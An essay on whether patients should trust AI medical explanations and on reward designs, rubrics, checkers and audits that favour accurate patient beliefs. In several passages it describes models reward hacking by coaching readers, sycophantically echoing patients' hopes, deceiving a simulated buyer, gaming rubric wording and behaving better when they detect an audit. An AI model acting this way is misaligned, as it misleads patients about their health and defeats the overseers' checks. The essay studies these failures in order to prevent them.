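*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers analysed the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The Lancet has since published the results, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs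 well in primary care settings*.

Patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after they chatted with AMIE and stayed higher after they had seen the doctor. Most patients rated AMIE favourably on nearly every question, but many gave neutral ratings for confidentiality and for honesty and trustworthiness. TechTarget calls this concern, which seems a little strong, since fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable rating on any question. A neutral rating is also sensible, because a patient who has just finished a chat can't know whether the system left something out.

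The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that AMIE caused the change in attitudes. A physician also watched every chat, then talked to the patient and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the questionnaire. Patients' answers may reflect the reassurance of having a doctor there as well as their opinion of the chatbot. Many of the researchers work for Google, which gains if patients accept the product.

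Better attitudes don't show that patients' trust is warranted. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its top suggestion was right in only 56%. Patients therefore had good reason to take the list seriously without settling on the first item. TechTarget mentions a patient who seemed to become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Whether that was a false alarm depends on how likely lymphoma was and how AMIE presented the possibility. Several clinic doctors thought that patients generally arrived less anxious, but the supervising physicians worried that such a system could reinforce health anxiety.

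### Whether honesty costs trust

Suppose an AI system tells a patient that it can't read part of her report. She should then trust what it says about that part less, which is the purpose of the admission. The loss of trust becomes a problem if she also stops believing what the system says about the parts it read correctly, or switches to a chatbot that sounds sure of everything.

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers became less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure", but this is weak evidence of how they would treat the system's next answer. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say, "You should not rely heavily on this answer", but his experiment didn't test such a warning. *Can users trust AI doctors?* suggests that frankness could help a chatbot persuade users, because those who consider it honest should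 be more willing to follow its advice. That is plausible, but a system can also seem honest by adding humble phrases to everything it writes.

Honesty can reduce trust even when nothing is uncertain. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 US adults to judge advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. For a character with chest discomfort, the advice was either to go to the emergency room or, because a heart attack was unlikely in this case, to treat acid reflux. The researchers considered both versions accurate, but people found advice that went against common sense less credible, especially about chest pain. Whether the advice fit common sense affected its credibility about as much as its source did, and sometimes more.

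People may find a correct, calming answer harder to believe than an alarming one. Their caution is partly reasonable, because an unnecessary trip to hospital is usually a smaller mistake than an untreated heart attack. Patients may similarly distrust a system that corrects their hopes. For example, a man who wrongly expects chemotherapy to cure him may find a chatbot that agrees with him more credible than one that tells him the truth.

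*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) found only a slight dip in trust, which was not statistically significant, after participants got one piece of wrong AI advice about a skin image. The researchers had expected a substantial fall. They may not have seen one because some participants didn't realise that the advice was wrong. The study also measured trust only over the next few images, so it doesn't show whether a patient would still trust a chatbot months after it misread her biopsy.

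Patients may seldom find out about errors at all. Suppose someone asks 20 medical questions in a year, one answer in ten is wrong, and she has a one in four chance of discovering each error. On average she gets two wrong answers, but there is a 60% chance that she discovers none:

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.25)^{20} \approx 0.60$$

False alarms are probably discovered more often than misleading reassurance. A woman who reads that the spot in her liver may be cancer will ask her doctor, who can tell her it is probably a cyst. Someone who reads that a lung nodule is nothing to worry about may not ask anyone.

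Experience could teach patients to trust the wrong systems. Two systems could be wrong equally often, one only by raising false alarms and the other only by giving misleading reassurance. If patients discovered 80% of the false alarms but 20% of the misleading reassurance, the reassuring system would seem to make a quarter as many mistakes. A system with access to later records could tell patients when an earlier explanation was wrong. Some would trust it less, but their trust would depend on how often it was wrong rather than on which errors they happened to notice.

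### Patients with less medical knowledge or no regular doctor

People who know little about medicine seem particularly vulnerable to overtrust. In the skin study, lay participants who were right only when the AI was right were 65.8% accurate before they saw its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for the others. This comparison probably overstates the link, because the AI was wrong about only two photographs, and weaker participants are more likely to misjudge both even without the AI's influence. The researchers also didn't measure health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Poor health literacy would also make a fluent explanation hard to check.

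The AMIE study included few of the people for whom this matters most. All participants were already patients at the clinic, had English listed as their primary language and used a computer rather than a phone. More than half said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, told TechTarget that patients' trust in medical AI seems to come from their relationships with human providers. People without a regular doctor have no such relationship to base their trust on.

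People who distrust medicine don't necessarily trust AI less. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism, which combines distrust in medical institutions with confidence in one's own judgement. More sceptical people rated an AI nurse as more competent and a human nurse as less competent. Earlier research links this scepticism to having no insurance and no primary care provider, so some of the people who trust AI most may have the fewest chances to check what it tells them. That link is indirect, though, and many people without a doctor can't afford one. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews in which some patients trusted a chatbot more because it was convenient and didn't judge them, particularly in groups with a history of distrusting the health system. These patients might ask a chatbot questions they would be too embarrassed to ask a doctor.

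Trusting an AI explanation too much or too little does more harm to someone without a doctor. If she believes a wrong explanation, probably nobody will correct it, and if she rejects a right one, she may not get another. A "check with your doctor" label is of little use to her. It would help her more to know which finding to ask about, how soon, and which local clinic or nurse line would take her call.

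## Designing rewards and checks that favour honest explanations

A patient without a doctor may have no one to correct a misleading explanation, so it is better if the system doesn't write one. Preference tuning rewards answers that raters like. A developer could keep the same training method but ask readers what they believe and plan to do after reading an explanation, instead of asking them to rate it. The model would earn its reward when their beliefs were accurate.

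### Rewarding accurate beliefs

With the report about the new lung nodule, one round of training could go as follows.

1. Clinicians read the report and choose the facts that matter for the patient's decisions, such as how likely the spot is to be cancer and what she should do next. They turn each fact into a question and write down the answer that the evidence supports.
2. The model writes several explanations of the report.
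3. People without medical training each read one explanation, without seeing the report. They state their beliefs as probabilities and describe what they would do.
4. The developer scores these answers against the evidence or against what later happened to the patient.
5. A training algorithm makes the model more likely to write explanations like those that scored well.

Let $b_k$ be the probability that a reader gives to statement $k$. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_k$ be the importance of the statement. The reward is then

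$$R = -\sum_k w_k (b_k - y_k)^2$$

This method applies the Brier score to the reader's belief instead of the model's stated confidence. A model that learns only to state its confidence accurately can write "about 30%" and then add so much encouragement that nobody believes the number. With this method, that encouragement would lower the model's reward, as would a false statement, an omission, soft wording or agreement with a mistaken belief, even if nobody spotted the fault in the text.

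### A patient with a 30% chance of survival

In a hypothetical example, a man has a 30% chance of living five years, and a developer tests three explanations of his prognosis on readers. The comforting one dwells on new treatments, and readers come away believing his chance is 60%. The plain one says that about 3 in 10 people in his position live that long, and readers estimate his chance at 33%. Readers of the grim one estimate it at 5%.

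| Explanation | Readers' belief | Loss if he survives | Loss if he dies | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.300 |
| Plain | 33% | 0.449 | 0.109 | 0.211 |
| Grim | 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.273 |

The comforting text has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 0.4^2 + 0.7 \times 0.6^2 = 0.300$. No explanation can reduce this below 0.210, because nobody knows in advance which patients will survive. The plain text's expected loss is within 0.001 of that minimum.

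Readers may still prefer the comforting text. Suppose they rate it 4.4 out of 5 and the plain one 3.8, a gap of 0.15 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The plain text leads by only 0.089 on accuracy, so if a developer added the ratings to the reward with a weight above about 0.6, the model would learn to write the comforting text. It is safer to use ratings only to choose between explanations that leave readers with almost equally accurate beliefs. The model can then learn to write "I'm sorry, this is hard news", as long as the sentence doesn't change what readers think the news is.

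The developer also has to score each reader separately, because a group split evenly between 6% and 60% would average 33% but have an average loss of 0.284.

### What researchers have tried so far

Nobody seems to have trained a system to explain patients' own results by rewarding it based on what real patients believe, so the proposal as a whole is untested. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

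In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write paragraphs about the subjects of trivia questions. A reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. To prepare the model for this training, they had it write many paragraphs on the same subject and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared.

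During training, a small model simulated the reader's forecasts. People who read the finished model's paragraphs made forecasts that were about as accurate as those of people who read text from a model trained only for factual accuracy, but much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions, though that test used only simulated readers. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore their existing beliefs about the answer, which a patient reading about his own cancer can't do.

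*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest medical work. It trained a very small Llama model to teach patients about their hospital discharge notes. The model first learned to imitate invented conversations about 8,000 invented notes. It then discussed another 2,000 notes with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o mini. The simulated patient then took a comprehension test, and the score determined the model's reward. The chatbot's messages became shorter and easier to read during training.

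Thirteen students then played patients in a 15-minute chat about a real note that they couldn't see. Those taught by the chatbot averaged 0.719 on the test, compared with 0.750 for those taught by an expert and 0.650 for those taught by other students. With four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's methods and results sections label the groups differently, though the text of the results consistently reports 0.719 for the chatbot. The researchers didn't measure invented content, and the reward could have missed it, since a false statement doesn't lower the reward if no question covers it.

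A reward can also take no account of the reader. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding a model for surface features of its text, such as length, diversity and sentence structure. A well-structured explanation could get a top score even if it omitted a cancer diagnosis.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalised a model directly for giving its listener false beliefs. The model played an estate agent trying to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. The researchers measured how much further from the truth the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house. This measure agreed with human ratings of deception better than four alternatives (a correlation of 0.788). Training the model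 to lower its score on this measure brought the score down to 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by the standard version of the same model.

The trained agent was also less successful at its task, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers don't consider this a significant sacrifice, but a company might, because it would mean losing about a quarter of its sales. A simpler method, in which the model imitated a filtered set of conversations, cut the deception score to 0.25 and barely affected success. These results show that a model can learn from a penalty on false beliefs, but both come from one sales task with a simulated buyer, so they don't show how well this would work for a scan report.

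### Simulated patients and coached answers

Training needs far more readers than a hospital could recruit, so developers will want to simulate them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much simulating readers matters. In their task, readers judged whether a person or an AI system had written a short social media post, with the help of an explanation that listed clues to look for but gave no verdict.

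The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small network to predict what people would decide after reading a post and an explanation. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that the network predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment with 693 people, those who read the resulting explanations were right 63.7% of the time. Accuracy was 55.1% when the training decisions came from a language model imitating a person, and 51.0%, about the same as guessing, when a language model picked the explanation it preferred.

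With the original explanations, the language model playing a person was right 76.4% of the time and real people 51.3%. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI text, so its decisions were weak evidence of which explanations help people who can't. A simulated patient probably has the same weakness. It has already learned that a spiky nodule suggests cancer, so it could answer correctly even from a softened explanation. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient may not behave like a real one.

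Developers therefore have to collect answers from real readers before they build a simulated one. A developer could ask several thousand people about invented reports, train a simulated reader on their answers, and test the finished system on new people. Even these readers would not be frightened, as a patient might be, and the volunteers in Shu and colleagues' study also had nothing to lose.

A model can also learn to coach its readers, for example by ending an explanation with "Remember: 30%", which a reader could repeat without understanding or believing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as optimisation that produces responses with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. One remedy it discusses is to reduce the reward where the prediction is uncertain. For a simulated reader, this would mean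 giving less credit to explanations unlike any that real people had read.

A developer could also improve the questions by drawing them at random from a large set, asking some several days later, and including decisions as well as facts. Open questions are the hardest to coach patients for, but the answers are also the hardest to score. One possible method, from *ElicitationGPT* (2024), uses language models to compare a written answer with the truth point by point, then applies a proper scoring rule. Nobody appears to have used it for teach-back, and it would still depend on a model correctly interpreting an answer such as "they want to rule things out".

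### Making neither reassurance nor alarm the safe choice

A developer who worries about missed cancers might want false hope to count for more than false alarm. Suppose an error costs ten times as much when the patient dies as when he survives. If his true chance of survival is $p$, the belief with the lowest expected loss is no longer $p$ but

$$b = \frac{p}{p + 10(1-p)}$$

For the man with a 30% chance, this is about 4%. The model would learn to take away nearly all of his hope.

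The measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used would have a similar effect on a prognosis. It takes the distance between belief and truth, which works for a settled fact, such as whether a house has a garage. For an uncertain outcome it rewards exaggeration, so readers would score best by believing that the man has no chance. An ordinary Brier score avoids both problems. The developer can then give serious questions more weight, so that "Do I need a biopsy?" counts for more than a question about the size of the nodule.

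The choice of training cases matters just as much. Suppose half of the reports carry a 60% risk of cancer and half a 2% risk. We can compare how much four habits raise the Brier loss above its minimum.

| Habit | Readers' belief | Serious reports | Harmless reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alarm | 60% | 0 | 0.336 | 0.168 |
| Always reassure | 2% | 0.336 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Always stay vague | 31% | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
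| Follow the evidence | 60% or 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this mix, alarm and reassurance receive the same penalty, and accuracy scores better than either. If only 5% of the reports were serious, as might happen in ordinary practice, constant reassurance would add just 0.017 to the average penalty. A developer who trained on an unadjusted sample could therefore get a reassuring system with an excellent score, so serious and harmless reports need separate scores.

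The logarithmic score that Band and colleagues used is stricter than the Brier score when a patient mistakes a small risk for none. It penalises believing 1% when the truth is 5% about seven times as much as believing 70% when the truth is 65%. But the penalty is infinite when a reader gives zero probability to what turns out to be true, as people sometimes do, so it needs a limit. Shu and colleagues set a minimum for their logarithmic reward for a similar reason.

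Evasion may also be a safe choice. Systems that learn to forecast events sometimes give no forecast, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests two penalties for this: the maximum Brier loss of 1, and 0.25, which is the loss a 50% forecast always gets. With the 0.25 penalty, giving no forecast of the man's survival would score better than the comforting text but worse than the plain one. For a patient whose chance really was 50%, giving no forecast would score the same as an honest forecast.

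Rewarding right answers as well as good probabilities also seems to discourage non-answers. With such a reward, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions. A reward based on the reader's beliefs has an advantage here, because the developer can still score what the reader believes after reading "Please ask your doctor".

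### Outcomes that arrive years later

A developer who waited five years to find out whether the man survived would have replaced the model several times by then. The developer can instead compare readers' estimates with the 30% figure and have results the same day. The squared error is 0.09 for the comforting text and 0.0009 for the plain one.

This works only if the 30% is right. Doctors' survival estimates for hospice patients in Chicago were mostly too optimistic, and a model trained on such estimates would learn the same optimism. If clinicians had put the man's chance at 45%, an explanation that led readers to estimate 45% would get a perfect score. Large registries of past patients are a better source, and later outcomes can show whether the estimates were sound. About 31 men like this one would be enough for the average gap between the comforting and plain texts to be twice its standard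 error.

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait in another way. In their shopping experiment, raters saw outcomes simulated by a model. The assistant couldn't improve these outcomes by sounding optimistic, because the simulation didn't depend on what the assistant had said. For the same reason, they argue, even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead. In a test with real people, this training led to better choices and more satisfaction than ordinary preference tuning.

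A medical version could tell raters that a man with low iron turned out to have bowel cancer. Because such cases are rare, the developer would also have to weight outcomes by harm or score beliefs directly.

### When an accurate belief hurts

A belief-based reward does not measure distress. The man who learns that he has a 30% chance may sleep badly for weeks, and the developer would still count the explanation as a success. Rewarding the system for making him feel better would bring back the original problem, so a more promising remedy is for the system to ask him first how much he wants to know.

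The developer would then need to adjust the reward to his answer. If he declined the survival figure, the developer would leave that question out and score only what he needs for a decision he faces now, plus whether he knows there is more to ask about. A model could then raise its score by persuading people not to ask, so the system should put the question to patients before the model has seen the report, in wording the model can't change. The emergency department trial of a voice assistant suggests that many patients will answer questions about their wishes, but no one seems to have tested whether asking first makes an AI explanation less distressing.

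### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also train models directly not to give in to unreasonable requests. Shan Chen and colleagues found that models complied with illogical medical requests, and reported that further training made them refuse more of these requests without hurting their performance on general tests. The shopping models that Liang and colleagues trained with simulated outcomes also did better on general tests that covered sycophancy, although their training was unrelated to sycophancy.

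Telling a model to be truthful is less dependable. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave this instruction to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its deception score in the house task rose from 0.67 under ordinary instructions to 0.75. The same instruction lowered the score of Gemma, a Google model, from 0.48 to 0.33.

Training against sycophancy risks teaching a model to contradict people. Suppose a patient correctly writes, "The liver spot is probably just a cyst, isn't it?" A system that objects would alarm her needlessly. The training examples should include hopeful and fearful patients, some right and some wrong, so that agreeing and disagreeing are equally likely to be correct.

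### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known set for medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each item as having a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a record of whether the answer met the criterion. Rubrics are a big improvement on asking raters which answer they prefer, because a physician decides in advance what matters, such as mentioning a biopsy.

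Adding up the points can still reward a softened explanation. Suppose a rubric for the nodule report gives these points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that cancer is the main concern | 8 |
| Mentions the tissue sample | 8 |
| Mentions the new lung spot | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 5 |
| Is kind | 4 |

A gentle answer that never mentions cancer gets 22 of the 30 points, one more than a clumsy, rather cold answer that includes all three facts. Physicians could prevent this by making the first two criteria compulsory, so that kindness can't make up for missing them.

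Developers also use rubrics as training rewards. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the medical model Baichuan-M2 trained it against a simulated patient and a program that generates clinical rubrics. Generating rubrics this way takes much less work, but training on them can reward the model for satisfying the wording of a criterion without informing anyone. The same report describes combining different rewards in one model as a recurring problem. This problem would arise with a belief-based reward too, since most developers would also keep rewarding answers that users like.

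### Facts that the model can't soften

A hospital could decide in advance that every explanation must include certain facts, which is a practical form of commitment. For a scan, these might be the radiologist's main concern, the recommended next step and its timing, and anything the scan leaves open. A clinician or a fixed template would supply the sentences, and the software would display them separately, unchanged:

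> The radiologist is concerned that the new spot in your lung could be cancer. The scan can't settle this. The report recommends a PET-CT scan and a tissue sample.

The model would write only the text around the facts, because giving it the facts and asking it to include them isn't enough. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, putting the verified answer in the models' instructions gave only modest protection against a user's challenges.

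*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for dividing the work like this. The researchers had models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 either answer medical questions themselves or rewrite physicians' answers. The rewritten answers stayed closest to the physicians' meaning, with a similarity of up to 0.93 out of 1, and patients preferred them for clarity and tone. No model did better than the physicians on measures of medical soundness, although the researchers simulated the expert judges. They note that their similarity score doesn't detect a wrong dose or a missing fact. A rewritten report could therefore score 0.93 and still omit the biopsy, which is the reason for not letting the model rewrite that sentence.

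The surrounding text can still undermine the fixed sentences, for example by adding "Radiologists have to mention this." A template may also be wrong for an unusual patient, or tell someone more than they wanted to know. Hospitals would have to test what readers believe after reading the whole page, and let patients choose in advance to hear the news from a person instead.

### Checking an explanation before the patient sees it

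A second model can compare each explanation with the record. It has to trace every sentence in the explanation to a source, which catches inventions, and also check that no important finding from the record has been left out.

Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, show why users' opinions can't replace such a check. They studied an AI system that gives lifestyle advice in a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. Nineteen users rated its tone 4.32 out of 5, and six cancer information specialists rated it 3.73. Two of the developers traced 31 statements of general advice by hand and couldn't find 22% of them in the source material, though they considered these harmless. They also found that 21% of the system's claims about users' own diaries didn't match the data. The samples are small, but users could evidently learn little from an appealing tone about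 where the advice came from.

Automated checkers make mistakes too, as the judge in the cancer treatment study by Kouzy and colleagues did. Suppose 1% of 100,000 explanations leave out something important, and a checker catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would find 800 omissions, miss 200 and raise 4,950 false flags. The false flags are tolerable if a flag only makes the system write a new draft. If every flag went to a doctor, about six out of seven would waste the doctor's time. The developer also shouldn't use the same checker for training and auditing, because a model can learn which phrases pass.

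Clinicians can catch mistakes that software misses if they have the right information. In the study by Ng and colleagues, specialists could not see users' diaries because of privacy rules, so the specialists could judge whether the advice was medically correct but not whether it fitted the user. A doctor who sees only the draft explanation likewise cannot judge whether it fits the patient.

The other danger is that reviewers approve drafts without reading them. One untested remedy is for the hospital to plant errors, for example by removing a serious finding from one draft in 50. A doctor who reviews 200 drafts a week would see about four of these each week, and within three months the hospital would have a rough idea of what share she catches. The software would have to stop these drafts from reaching patients. The hospital could also ask her to write down the main finding before she sees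 the draft, much as Xu and colleagues recommend for diagnoses. Both measures take time, and a hospital that adopted AI to save time may not want them.

### Audits that change only the patient's mood

An auditor can give a system the same report with a neutral, a hopeful and a frightened message, then ask lay readers of each explanation to estimate the risk. These invented results are for a report where the evidence supports a risk of about 50%:

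| Patient's message | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 30% |
| Hopeful | 35% | 30% |
| Frightened | 62% | 30% |

System A changes the facts to suit the patient's mood, while System B misleads every patient in the same way. System B would pass an audit that looked only for differences between the messages, so the auditor also needs to compare the messages with the facts. The wording may reasonably differ, since a frightened person needs a kinder answer, so the test should measure what patients believe and plan to do rather than how similar the texts are.

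Such audits cost less than trials on patients. If a system mentioned a recommended biopsy in 98% of neutral conversations and 93% of those where the patient was hopeful, about 270 explanations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experiments on warmth and on patients' beliefs have used paired messages to find errors, but nobody has shown that regular audits make explanations more honest. A model might also detect that a case is invented and behave better than usual. Auditors can reduce this risk by using real reports, with the patients' permission and their names removed, and by repeating the audit after every update.

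### Incident reports and payment for understanding

Hospitals could also collect reports of explanations that misled patients. These reports would be useful for finding new kinds of failure but poor for estimating how often they happen. People are more likely to discover a false alarm than misleading reassurance, so a supplier could reduce complaints by making every explanation more soothing. To avoid this, hospitals should also check a random sample of explanations, including those that nobody complained about.

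Part of an AI supplier's fee could depend on whether patients understand their results. Every three months, independent staff would call 200 randomly chosen patients, ask what they had learned and what they planned to do, and compare the answers with the records. If 80% understood, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the fee shouldn't depend on small changes in that percentage.

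The supplier would then have a reason to coach patients for the call, or to avoid those who are hard to teach. The hospital could limit this by choosing the patients itself, changing the questions, and setting separate targets for serious and harmless results. The callers would also need training, because some patients would first learn from the call that they might have cancer. No hospital appears to have paid for AI explanations this way, so we can only guess at the effects. But a supplier whose fee depended on patients' understanding would at least lose money when a pleasant explanation left someone with the wrong idea.
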